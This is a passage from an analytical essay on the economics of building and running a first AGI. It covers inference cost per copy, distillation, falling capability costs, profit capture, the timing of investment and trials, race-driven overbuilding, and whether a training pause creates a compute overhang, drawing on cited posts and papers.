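devrandom expects the copies to form a "collective superintelligence", since they would share the same parameters and could all receive any improvement at once. Several readers doubted this. One pointed out that combining many calls to GPT-4 had brought only small gains in intelligence, and expected groups of AIs to resemble human organisations, which get more done than an individual but aren't much smarter. Others noted that identical copies would share the same blind spots.

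Readers also disagreed about whether the copies could pool what they learned. One objected that training a model on a new task tends to make it worse at others, so nobody could merge a million separately trained copies into one. Another replied that the copies don't need to train separately. Each could send its hardest examples to a central cluster of a few thousand chips, which would keep training one model and regularly send out updates. This seems a workable way to spread knowledge, but it doesn't solve how to divide a difficult project among a million workers.

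These objections matter a great deal for how suddenly an AGI might lead to superintelligence, but much less for whether it repays its cost, because the builder can earn money from a million copies working separately for different customers. One reader thought a million additional workers would have a large but not necessarily transformative economic effect, and even that would probably justify the investment.

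### An AGI that fills the whole cluster

At the other extreme, one copy might need all two million chips to work at human speed. The recipe's model would need that many if it generated almost eight million tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of output. The table shows what a copy costs at the same rent as before.

| Chips for one copy | Copies on the $50 billion cluster | Cost of one copy per hour |
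|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (the formula's figure) | 7.8 million | $1.20 |
| 22 | 91,000 | $100 |
| 100 | 20,000 | $460 |
| 1 million | 2 | $4.6 million |
| 2 million | 1 | $9.1 million |

An AGI that does the work of one $100-an-hour professional breaks even at about 22 chips, or $550,000 of hardware. If it needs the whole cluster, an hour of its work must be worth $9.1 million. The break-even value is lower if the chips have no other use. Spread over four years, their purchase price is $1.4 million an hour, and 6 GW of electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $500,000. But while customers are competing for chips, the firm gives up the full rent by using them itself.

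Few tasks are worth that much, and those that are involve results that apply to a huge amount of spending:

- **Its own efficiency:** OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about $50 billion. A method that saved 10% of a bill that size would be worth $5 billion a year, which pays for about 550 hours, or 23 days.
- **Chip design:** a design that does 5% more work for the same money is also worth about $5 billion to a firm buying $100 billion of chips, though the firm would have to wait for factories to make them.
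- **Other research:** a discovery that brings in $10 billion would pay for about 1,100 hours.

However valuable the task, an AGI that fills the cluster is worth running for long only if no available person could do the task, or if the AGI could do it much sooner. If an ordinary researcher could find the 10% saving in 550 hours, the firm could pay that person $55,000 instead of giving up $5 billion. An AGI that only matched a good researcher at human speed would not satisfy the fifth premise, even though building it would be a great scientific achievement.

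The firm could still run it occasionally. A hundred hours would cost about $900 million and might be enough to convince investors, or to show engineers which parts of its reasoning they could remove. Between these sessions, the firm could go back to using the chips to serve customers.

*Counting AGIs* prompted a debate about how long such an AGI would stay inefficient. One commenter expects the first transformative system to use every available method of applying more compute while it runs, because developers will reach that level by combining them all. Another agrees that the first AGI might work this way, but thinks it would find easy savings that cut its costs sharply within hours or days. A sceptic replied that the developer would gain something like one Einstein, which might speed up existing laboratories by a factor of 1.2.

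We can put rough numbers on the sceptic's view. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.2 each year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, the cost would take almost ten years to fall by a factor of 91,000, from $9.1 million an hour to $100. If the AGI made that progress 1.2 times as fast, it would take about eight years. The cost could fall that far within days only if the first AGI were enormously wasteful in ways that human engineers had missed and a single copy could quickly identify. Its makers might well have missed a lot while rushing to get it working, but it would be very surprising if they had missed savings that large.

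### Distillation and the price of the first copies

AI Impacts expects an expensive first AGI to remain rare. In 2021, *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* made a similar argument about language models. Writing 750 words with GPT-3 cost 6 cents, so with a model that had 1,000 times as many parameters it would cost $60, about what a good human writer charges. The post suggests as a rule of thumb that human-level AI would be transformative only once its copies outnumbered people, which would require many new supercomputers.

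One reply was that OpenAI's price was far above the cost of its hardware. At normal reading speed, 6 cents for 750 words comes to $1.20 an hour, which a commenter calculated was about 250 times the cost of renting the chips on a long contract. Renting them on demand would cost about ten times more, but OpenAI's price would still be much higher. At the long-contract rate, the $60 would fall to about 24 cents. The post's author accepted that the lower hardware cost was probably more realistic.

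Branwen replied that developers can shrink a model after training it. The usual technique is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers or chains of reasoning. He argued that building a big, slow model is the most reliable way to get a small, fast one. As a precedent, he noted that AI systems that played Go at master level cost more to run than human masters for only a few months in 2016.

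The post's author doubted that distillation would save so much. In one experiment, a model distilled to a fifth of the original size lost most of the larger model's advantage. Branwen replied that the same experiment was encouraging, because developers could remove 99% of the model and still keep about a third of its advantage. Both descriptions can be true, but an AGI that kept only a third of its improvement over an ordinary model might no longer be an AGI.

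If distillation works, it would add little to the compute needed for the $50 billion recipe. Suppose the full model writes ten trillion tokens and developers use them to train a model one tenth the size. Writing the tokens takes 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training the smaller model takes 0.8 × 10²⁶, together less than 2% of the compute used in the original run. The cluster could do both in about two days at full efficiency, and each copy of the smaller model would cost 12 cents an hour to run.

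The same procedure is impossible for an AGI that fills the whole cluster. At ten tokens a second, a single copy would need more than 30,000 years to write ten trillion tokens. It would write about 315 million in a year, and developers would have to train the smaller model on those, perhaps along with the most useful parts of the AGI's hidden reasoning. Distillation therefore helps least when the AGI is most expensive to run, and engineers would have to depend more on other savings.

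### The cost of a completed task

Today's AI agents provide some evidence about how these costs change. The research organisation METR measures how long a task takes people, and finds the length of task that agents can complete half the time. That length has grown from a few seconds for GPT-2 to several hours for later models. Ord asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of those tasks is growing too. If the cost grows faster than the length, AI becomes more expensive relative to people as it becomes able to replace them.

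Ord, a philosopher who studies long-term risks, finds moderate evidence that the hourly costs of leading AI models are rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared each AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task, and found that the ratio hadn't risen across successive leading models. When it excluded every run that cost more than 1/32 of the human price, the length of tasks that AI could do still doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence against the idea that heavy spending on each task explains most of the progress, although METR's tasks are mainly in software.

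Costs can also rise because long tasks fail more often. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* considers an agent that is equally likely to fail in any hour of work. If it completes 8-hour tasks half the time, it completes 40-hour tasks once in 32 attempts. At $1.20 an hour, 32 full attempts cost about $1,500, less than the $4,000 a professional would charge. But if a person paid $100 an hour has to spend two hours checking each attempt, checking adds $6,400. The post concludes that human verification is the main cost of complex tasks. It also considers a model in which the risk of failure changes during the task, and there the cost rises less steeply with task length. An AGI that could reliably notice its own mistakes would avoid much of this expense, but a system that fell just short of AGI might not.

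A capability also gets cheaper after it first appears. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's point that reinforcement learning often works by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which customers pay for each time, but argues that this burden is temporary. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems in a difficult mathematics test, and by December another model needed 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, but the total cost still fell threefold in eight months.

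*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, so its estimates account for models that use more tokens. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold each year, while the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold. Both can be true because developers use each saving to build systems that do more and cost more. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

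Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in list prices. The differences come largely from what each study follows:

| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman, as cited by Zhu | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | About 13 times |
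| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 estimate | Cost of reaching a fixed capability | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for quality, across models on sale | 1.7 times (40%) |

Zhu's index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and didn't fall in the last seven months. His data don't establish that the cost per completed task fell, but they are too limited to rule out a fast decline. He had token counts from only one date and had to apply them to every earlier month, so his figures can't reflect any drop in the number of tokens models use. His index is a better guide to what customers pay across the market, while the cost of reaching a fixed capability is more relevant to an AGI that already exists.

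If that cost falls tenfold a year, an AGI that first costs $9.1 million an hour to run will cost $100 an hour in about five years. If it falls fivefold a year, that will take seven years. The 100-chip version, which starts at $460 an hour, would get there in less than a year at either rate. Costs might fall faster at first, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. However, Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that very small models may never have strong general abilities. An expensive first AGI would therefore probably stay rare for a few years at most if it needed hundreds of chips, but perhaps for most of a decade if it needed millions.

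### Who would keep the money

Even if an AGI's work is worth more than its hardware costs, the builder may not get most of the difference, because competition could push profits towards zero, as Jones worried. Competition didn't stop Anthropic from taking in $17 billion in one quarter, when its rivals included OpenAI, Google and models that anyone can download. But high revenue doesn't guarantee a profit, and OpenAI is still using up cash.

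Zhu's data suggest that developers have kept their prices up by releasing better models, usually at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability has fallen partly because markups have shrunk, but more because algorithms have improved. A developer can therefore charge high prices while its model is better than its rivals', but loses that advantage when they catch up.

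Developers may also be able to charge more for more capable systems. One contributor to *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* argues that a task twice as long can be worth more than twice as much. This is plausible, since an agent that can finish a whole project saves the customer from managing each part of it.

An AGI builder's profit would depend on how long its lead lasted. With 7.8 million copies and a lead of six months, the firm could sell 34 billion hours of work. A profit of 73 cents an hour would recover the $25 billion of rent it gave up during training. If each copy needed 100 chips, the firm would have only 88 million hours to sell. It would have to charge about $745 an hour to cover $460 for hardware and $285 towards the lost rent. Some specialists charge that much, but it would be too expensive for most office work.

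The cheap version might have trouble finding enough customers at first. 7.8 million copies working around the clock would supply as many hours as 23 million people working eight-hour days, or about a sixth of the full-time American workforce. That much extra labor would lower the price of that work. But the firm needs only about $2 an hour, so the price could fall 98% from $100 before the project lost money.

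After rivals catch up, the gain would go mainly to customers if chips were plentiful, because competing sellers would cut the price towards the cost of hardware. If chips were scarce, it would go mainly to whoever owned them, as Byrnes argues in the comments on *Counting AGIs*. A company whose AGI can do any remote job can outbid every other customer for cloud computing, then use its earnings to rent more. If two companies have an AGI, they bid against each other for the cloud provider's chips, which run AGIs whichever company wins. In the $50 billion example, a chip that runs almost four copies, each doing $100 of work an hour, could in principle rent for up to $385 an hour instead of $4.60.

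Another commenter replied that this would take time, because customers must first decide to buy the AGI's work and existing contracts tie up much of the hardware. Those contracts would also affect who profits. A laboratory with long leases at fixed prices would keep the gain until the leases expired, while one that had to rent chips at the new price would pay most of it to the chips' owner. Google would be better placed than either because it could earn money from both the AGI and the chips.

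## Whether to spend at once, in stages or later

A firm that expects an AGI to earn back its cost might earn more by building it later. The hardware may be cheaper next year, and better methods may reduce how much of it the AGI needs. A small trial might also show that the recipe doesn't work, which would save the firm most of the money. If these advantages are large enough, the sixth premise is false, and the AGI arrives late even though a firm could build it at once. Competition makes waiting less attractive, because a rival may take the customers.

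### When a later start gives an earlier finish

Waiting to buy hardware can make a long computation finish sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a light-hearted paper, assumes that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that needs 41.2 months on today's computer would then need only 26 months on one bought a year from now. Somebody who waits a year to start would therefore finish more than three months sooner.

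The same reasoning applies to a training run. Let W be the cost of the run today, B the amount the firm can spend on it each year, and g the continuous yearly rate at which the cost falls.

1. If the firm starts now, the run takes W/B years.
2. If it waits t years, the cost falls to W × e^(−gt), so the run finishes at time t + (W/B) × e^(−gt).
3. A short delay postpones the start by its own length and shortens the run by g × W/B times that length. It brings the finish forward only if g × W/B is more than 1, which means that the run would otherwise last longer than 1/g.
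4. For a longer run, the best plan is to wait until its length has shrunk to 1/g. That takes (1/g) × ln(gW/B) years.

Suppose the price of hardware halves every 2.5 years and methods improve threefold a year, near the lower end of the estimates for language models. Then g is 0.28 + 1.10 = 1.38 per year, and 1/g is about nine months.

| Length of the run if it starts today | Best delay | Finish with that delay | Time saved |
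|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 4 months | None |
| 1 year | 3 months | 11.5 months | Two weeks |
| 2 years | 9 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 5 years | 17 months | 26 months | 34 months |

The $50 billion run takes four months, so a firm that can pay for all the chips gains no time by waiting. The rule matters more when a firm can pay for a recipe only gradually. If a recipe cost $1 trillion when it appeared and the firm could spend $200 billion a year on it, waiting 17 months before starting would let the firm finish almost three years sooner.

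Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived the same limit in *The longest training run* by fixing a deadline and finding when a developer should start to do the most computation by then. If only hardware improves, the best run lasts 3.6 years. Progress in methods shortens this to 1.2 years, and growing budgets shorten it further, to 6.5 months. But a growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips during the run. If it can, it should start with the chips it can afford and add more as money comes in, which raises the limit to about ten months.

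Epoch AI later updated the figure for hardware and methods to 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. It also found that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027. Developers have therefore mostly kept their runs shorter than the limit, but they may have done so just to release their models early.

The rule also depends on trends that could stop. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same advice to scientists planning large computations, warns that the steady growth in computer speed will end at some point. A laboratory that already has its chips gains from waiting only through better methods, so its limit is about 11 months. Anthropic would have needed 16 months for the $50 billion run with the chips it was using at the end of 2025. If it had first waited four months for better methods, it would have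 finished only about one month sooner.

### What a year's delay would save

Waiting may be cheaper even when starting now gives the earliest finish. At the same rates of progress, a project that costs $100 billion now would cost about $25 billion if started a year later, so building now is worthwhile only if having the AGI a year earlier is worth more than $75 billion. A year's delay would save about $37 billion on the $50 billion recipe.

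The value of a year depends mainly on how many copies of the AGI the cluster can run. The table shows how much each hour of the AGI's work would have to earn, after electricity and other running costs, to make up for the $37 billion.

| Chips for one copy | Hours of work the cluster could do in a year | Necessary earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 68 billion | $0.55 |
| 100 | 175 million | $210 |
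| 2 million | 8,760 | $4.3 million |

If the AGI is cheap to run, the firm has almost no reason to wait. If each copy needs 100 chips, waiting is probably better unless the AGI does the work of expensive specialists. If one copy fills the cluster, the firm should almost certainly wait, unless it has a use for the AGI as valuable as a cheaper chip design.

The $37 billion is probably too high for a firm that would own the chips anyway. Such a firm gives up only the rent it could have earned during the training run, which is at least $25 billion, so a year's delay would save it about $19 billion. Hardware may also not get cheaper during the delay. Chip rents, for example, rose in early 2026.

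Most of the expected saving comes from better methods, which somebody has to invent. A firm that stops working on the recipe must rely on other people's research, and the leading laboratories have become secretive. If everyone waits, the recipe may hardly improve.

A firm can get some of the benefit of waiting without losing much time. Buildings and power usually take longer to get than chips, so it can start on those at once and choose its chips as late as the manufacturers allow. It can keep improving the recipe during construction, then order fewer chips if the improvements reduce the number it needs.

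### Paying for a trial first

Suppose a recipe costs $1 trillion to follow and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the AGI is worth $3 trillion, and otherwise the firm gets nothing. Paying the full amount at once loses money on average:

0.2 × $3 trillion − $1 trillion = −$0.4 trillion

Now suppose a $100 billion trial would settle whether the recipe works. The firm pays for the trial, and spends the $1 trillion only if the result is good:

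0.2 × ($3 trillion − $1 trillion) − $0.1 trillion = $0.3 trillion

The trial makes the project worthwhile because it saves $1 trillion in the four cases out of five where the recipe fails. More generally, if p is the chance of success, C the cost of the full project and k the cost of the trial, testing first is better when (1 − p) × C is greater than k. How much the AGI would be worth doesn't affect this comparison, as long as the trial doesn't delay the AGI or reduce its value.

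Real trials are less reliable. If a quarter of the recipes that don't work also passed this trial, the plan would be worth only $0.1 trillion, and if more than three eighths of them passed, the plan would lose money. This unreliability would be a serious problem for a recipe that does nothing impressive at small scale.

The firm might also recover part of the money if the full project failed, since the chips have other uses. If it recovered half, the $1 trillion bet would break even on average without any trial. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made a similar argument in July 2024, though about much smaller sums. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes him as saying that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, partly because the infrastructure would be useful anyway. A firm would probably recover less than half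 if it had to find other customers for $1 trillion of chips just after its AGI project had failed.

Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in tenfold steps, deploying the products of each step and checking the returns before they pay for the next. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least $10 trillion. Overestimating the returns on that investment would be extremely expensive. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

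Increasing spending tenfold at each stage limits the loss if the project fails early, but not if it fails late. If a firm spends $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion, the last stage accounts for 90% of the total. If the recipe worked at the first two scales and failed at the third, the firm would still waste nearly all the money.

How long each step takes depends on what the firm needs to find out. A training run can show within months whether the recipe works, but it takes longer to learn whether customers will pay for the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, might let investors judge the returns before a product goes on sale. For an AGI recipe, much of the uncertainty is technical, and the firm could test the recipe on chips it already has while builders prepare the larger site. The test would then cause little delay,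 though the firm would lose money on the site if it had to cancel.

### Uncertain demand and bankruptcy

Even a chief executive who expects AGI soon may not want to order all the hardware at once. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as his own forecasts might seem to justify. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he has to order them before he knows how much revenue they will bring in.

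Amodei gave an example in which Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year and reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2027. It could then afford compute costing $1 trillion a year. But if it bought that much and revenue were only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The same would happen if the growth came a year late or revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold. So he buys less than he would need in the best case and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away.

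Anthropic's commitments had nevertheless reached about $900 billion by November. Spreading the payments over many years gives the company time to grow enough to afford them, but the risk remains because it can't cancel most of the contracts.

Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses", because the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research if other firms didn't hire them. This is a good answer if the AGI already exists and is cheap to run, but it doesn't help a firm that orders hardware for 2027 and gets its AGI in 2028, which was Amodei's worry.

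### The GATE model's $25 trillion

Epoch AI has also built an economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), in which the best amount to spend is enormous. Spending on chips and research increases the compute available to train and run AI. With more compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people do for pay, so the economy produces more and can spend more on AI. An imaginary planner chooses the spending that maximizes the total value of people's consumption, now and in the future.

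*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of the world's output. That is about 34 times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. The figure is high mainly because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation produced that much value a year, bringing it forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion.

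The model already includes a penalty for building too fast. If K is the existing stock of capital and I is the amount the planner adds in a year, the cost is:

I + a × I² / (2K)

The constant a sets the extra cost of building faster. If a is one year, adding capital fast enough to double the stock in a year raises the price of each unit by 50%. Adding it ten times as fast raises the price to six times the normal level. But the formula sets no minimum construction time, so a planner who pays enough can always have the hardware sooner. Epoch AI, which calls the $25 trillion figure dubious, notes that GATE doesn't explicitly include such delays. Amodei similarly said that nobody could fill an order for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027.

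Users of the model can also make the planner uncertain about how much work AI can ever do. In some possible futures, AI stops improving after a certain amount of training compute. All the futures look identical up to that point, so the planner can rule out the ones where AI stops improving only by training a larger AI model. Potlogea and Ho set the chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks at 50%, and also reduced the benefit that investors expect from research. With both changes, the best investment fell to about 15% of world output, or $16 trillion.

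So much doubt reduces investment by only about a third, probably because the model's bad outcome is still very good. The world economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, whereas a firm whose recipe fails gets nothing comparable. The model's planner also collects benefits that would go to a real firm's customers and rivals, and it can't go bankrupt.

Potlogea and Ho don't fully understand why actual investment is so much lower than in the model. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or high taxes, or that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They consider the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but still treat the results as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI. That conclusion is reasonable for society as a whole, but it doesn't imply that any single firm should spend more.

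Investment in stages could still reach very large sums. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10–15 GW of computing capacity in 2026 and would add about 300 GW in 2029 if additions tripled each year. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 addition alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The bank UBS expects much slower growth. It forecasts AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

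### The fear of coming second

Everything so far assumes that the AGI will be just as valuable if the firm builds it later. Suppose instead that two firms can each build it for $100 billion now or $25 billion in a year. The first to build it earns $300 billion. If both build it at the same time, they share this equally. A firm whose rival has already built it gives up and earns nothing. The table shows each firm's profit.

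| | Firm B builds now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds now** | $50 billion each | A gets $200 billion, B gets nothing |
| **Firm A waits** | A gets nothing, B gets $200 billion | $125 billion each |

A earns more by building now whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build now and earn $50 billion each, although each would have earned $125 billion if both had waited. The $75 billion difference is what each would have saved by waiting.

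If four such firms all build now, they spend $400 billion to share $300 billion, so each loses $25 billion. At least one of them would have done better to stay out, but a firm that has to order its hardware two years ahead may not know how many others have ordered theirs.

The pressure to hurry is weaker if coming second is still profitable. In the two-firm example, a firm whose rival builds now would do better to wait if it could earn more than $75 billion by coming second. This could well happen, since DeepSeek took only four months to match o1, and a published recipe is easier to copy than o1 was. The second firm could also learn from the first firm's mistakes, or watch the first firm's trial instead of paying for one.

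In the interview with Patel, Amodei asked whether a firm would gain much more by spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei accepted there would be some gain but thought the risk of bankruptcy outweighed it. He also argued that extra training compute brings diminishing returns, so a firm that spends somewhat less than its rival gets only a slightly worse model. That is true when models improve gradually, but not for a recipe with a sharp threshold, because a firm that stopped at 70% of the necessary compute might have no AGI at all.

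### Booms that go too far

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described his own decision in similar terms in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. He argued that if superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has planned for five, the company will be badly placed for the most important technology in history. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to US data centres and infrastructure through 2028.

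Other executives are more worried about their competitors' spending than their own. In September 2026, according to Kiplinger, Altman said that OpenAI would use all its planned compute very profitably, but that some new cloud companies were planning to build gigantic amounts of compute without the revenue or buyers to support them. In December 2025 Amodei said that some companies were taking far too much risk. These statements are weak evidence about which firm is right, since each chief executive needs investors to trust their own plans. But they fit the four-firm example, in which each plan could be profitable if the others didn't go ahead.

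Investors can overinvest without being foolish. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), a note giving a Federal Reserve economist's own views, models investors who know that a new technology is valuable but not how much capital it can profitably use. Output rises in proportion to capital up to that amount, so they discover the limit only when they pass it and output falls short of what they expected.

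Suppose investors give a 50% chance that the technology can use only $1 trillion of capital, a 20% chance that it can use $2 trillion, a 10% chance that it can use $4 trillion and a 20% chance that it can use more. If the first $1 trillion pays off, the chance that the limit is $2 trillion is 40%. If the second pays off too, the chance that the limit is $4 trillion is 33%. Each success makes investors more optimistic and so more willing to take a larger step, until one step is too large. Li shows that this happens when the chance of reaching the limit falls quickly enough as investment grows. In one of his examples, the boom lasts nine years before investors overshoot.

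Li says that nineteenth-century railways and canals raised productivity but left too much capacity. In the 1990s, companies laid optical fibre that was still unused, or "dark", when the boom ended. US investment in equipment and intellectual property reached 11.5% of the economy in 2000, and was only slightly lower in the first quarter of 2026. Li adds that a winner-takes-all race can produce the same kind of boom among many firms, and thinks competition in AI resembles such a race. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hold back investment to prevent a bust.

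AI spending has so far followed the rising part of this pattern. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts have raised their forecasts of five large firms' capital spending for 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Some investors think the firms are already spending too much. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell 6.1% in a day after it raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 if revenue is too low.

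UBS thinks selective delays and mergers are more likely than a broad collapse. A method that sharply reduced the compute AI needs is one thing that would make it reconsider its forecasts. So a firm that buys early takes the risk that methods will suddenly improve, while a firm that waits is hoping they will.

A bust could make an AGI easier to build. The financial historian John Turner, quoted in Mint, calls a boom a "useful bubble" if investors lose money but society gains infrastructure. If AI firms overbuild and then fail, their data centres will probably be for sale or rent at low prices. If a recipe for AGI appeared soon afterwards, there would be a large hardware overhang, although the surviving firms might have trouble persuading investors to fund another big AI project.

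### How sure a firm must be to skip the trial

Rivals make a trial more expensive because it takes time. Let d be the value the firm loses through this delay if the recipe works. Testing first is then better than paying for everything at once when:

(1 − p) × C > k + p × d

For the $1 trillion recipe with its $100 billion trial and $3 trillion prize, the best decision depends on p and d as follows:

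| Loss from the delay | Chance of success at which a trial is worthwhile | Chance above which the firm should skip it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| $0.5 trillion | 7% | 60% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 45% |
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 36% |
| $1.7 trillion or more | Never | 33% |

Without rivals, the firm should skip the trial only if it is at least 90% sure that the recipe works. If the delay would cost it $1 trillion, it should skip the trial even if the recipe is slightly more likely to fail than to work. A firm that fears losing most of the prize should therefore skip the trial even though its spending will often be wasted, which is another way races can cause overbuilding.

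Whether a firm should run a trial depends on its own estimate of p. The original argument assumes that somebody has already found a recipe for AGI, which puts p close to 1 and makes a trial seem pointless, but the firm would probably have heard many confident claims about recipes that later failed. For the $50 billion recipe, an intermediate run takes about five weeks. A firm still waiting for its data centre can do this run on other chips without losing any time, so it should test the recipe unless it is almost certain that the recipe works. Once the data centre has its chips, skipping the test makes sense only if the firm is confident in the recipe and five weeks could decide who builds AGI first.

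## Whether a pause would build up an overhang

In the two-firm example, both firms would earn more if something made them both wait. A government could make them wait by banning large training runs for a few years, or the firms could agree to wait. Some people also favour such a pause because it would give safety researchers and governments more time to prepare for AGI. A common objection is that manufacturers would go on making more and better chips during the pause, so that once it ended, firms could suddenly make their training runs many times larger.

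Sam Altman used a version of this argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wanted AGI to arrive soon, but he wanted the takeoff, the transition from the first AGI to far more capable systems, to be slow. He wrote that a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI arrived early, "due to less of a compute overhang", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

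Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about what he meant. One objected that if AGI came very soon, firms could still make their training runs much larger, so the overhang would be large. Another took him to mean that after a ten-year delay, chips would be so much better that an AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader was talking about the overhang for training, and the second about the overhang for running an AGI. The overhang for training was considerable in 2023, since the largest known run grew about 24-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The overhang for running an AGI grows as long as chips improve and nobody builds one.

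Altman later tried to raise money for chip production, which would enlarge the overhang he had warned about. This inconsistency, noted in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, is a reason to doubt how much the argument influenced him, but the argument could still be correct.

### Catching up or resuming at the old rate

In his AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute causes rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The limit must end suddenly, or firms must find a way around it. Progress must also be able to return most of the way to where it would have been. He describes two extreme models of what happens when a pause ends:

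- **Full catch-up:** progress has an underlying curve, and laboratories jump back to it as soon as they can.
- **Resumption:** progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years.

He thinks the truth is somewhere between them but doesn't know where. If firms recover a share c of the progress they missed during a pause of T years, the lasting delay is (1 − c) × T years. For example, if the pause lasts three years and firms recover half of the missed progress, the lasting delay is 18 months.

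The answer also matters to a laboratory that pauses alone. After a six-month pause, it keeps its lead over its rivals if it can catch up fully, but loses six months of that lead if it can only resume at the old rate.

As one test, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had done a training run of that size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, a firm with a stockpile of chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the firm would also need the methods and experience that developers gained in the years between, including from intermediate training runs.

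He also lists ways in which AI progress leads to further progress. Better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and help produce training data. A pause interrupts all of these, which makes full catch-up less likely. But a ban on bigger training runs would leave existing models on sale. Anthropic could still earn billions of dollars from them, and its engineers could still use them to write code.

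Whether firms can evade a limit depends partly on its size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 of the $25,000 chips from earlier examples for almost four months, which would be hard to hide from a determined inspector, but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP would take one chip a little over a day. Stein-Perlman notes that even a fixed high threshold gets harder to enforce as the total amount of compute grows. A limit in one country would also give laboratories elsewhere an advantage, and some firms might try to move.

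A limit could end suddenly if it expires, if courts strike it down, or if a rival country's progress alarms the government. Stein-Perlman therefore advises legislators to decide in advance what will follow. He suggests a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs, rather than a fixed ceiling that disappears.

### Heninger's search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and summarised his answer as "No". He searched the 135 entries in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and 21 case studies from an AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress, examining several hundred graphs in all. He was looking for a steady trend that something outside the technology had interrupted, followed by unusually fast growth back to the trend. The growth also had to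 come from an input, such as engines or steel, that had kept improving during the interruption.

The nearest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft by then, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before they stopped rising again. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on record-breaking cars. If the technology had been more valuable, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

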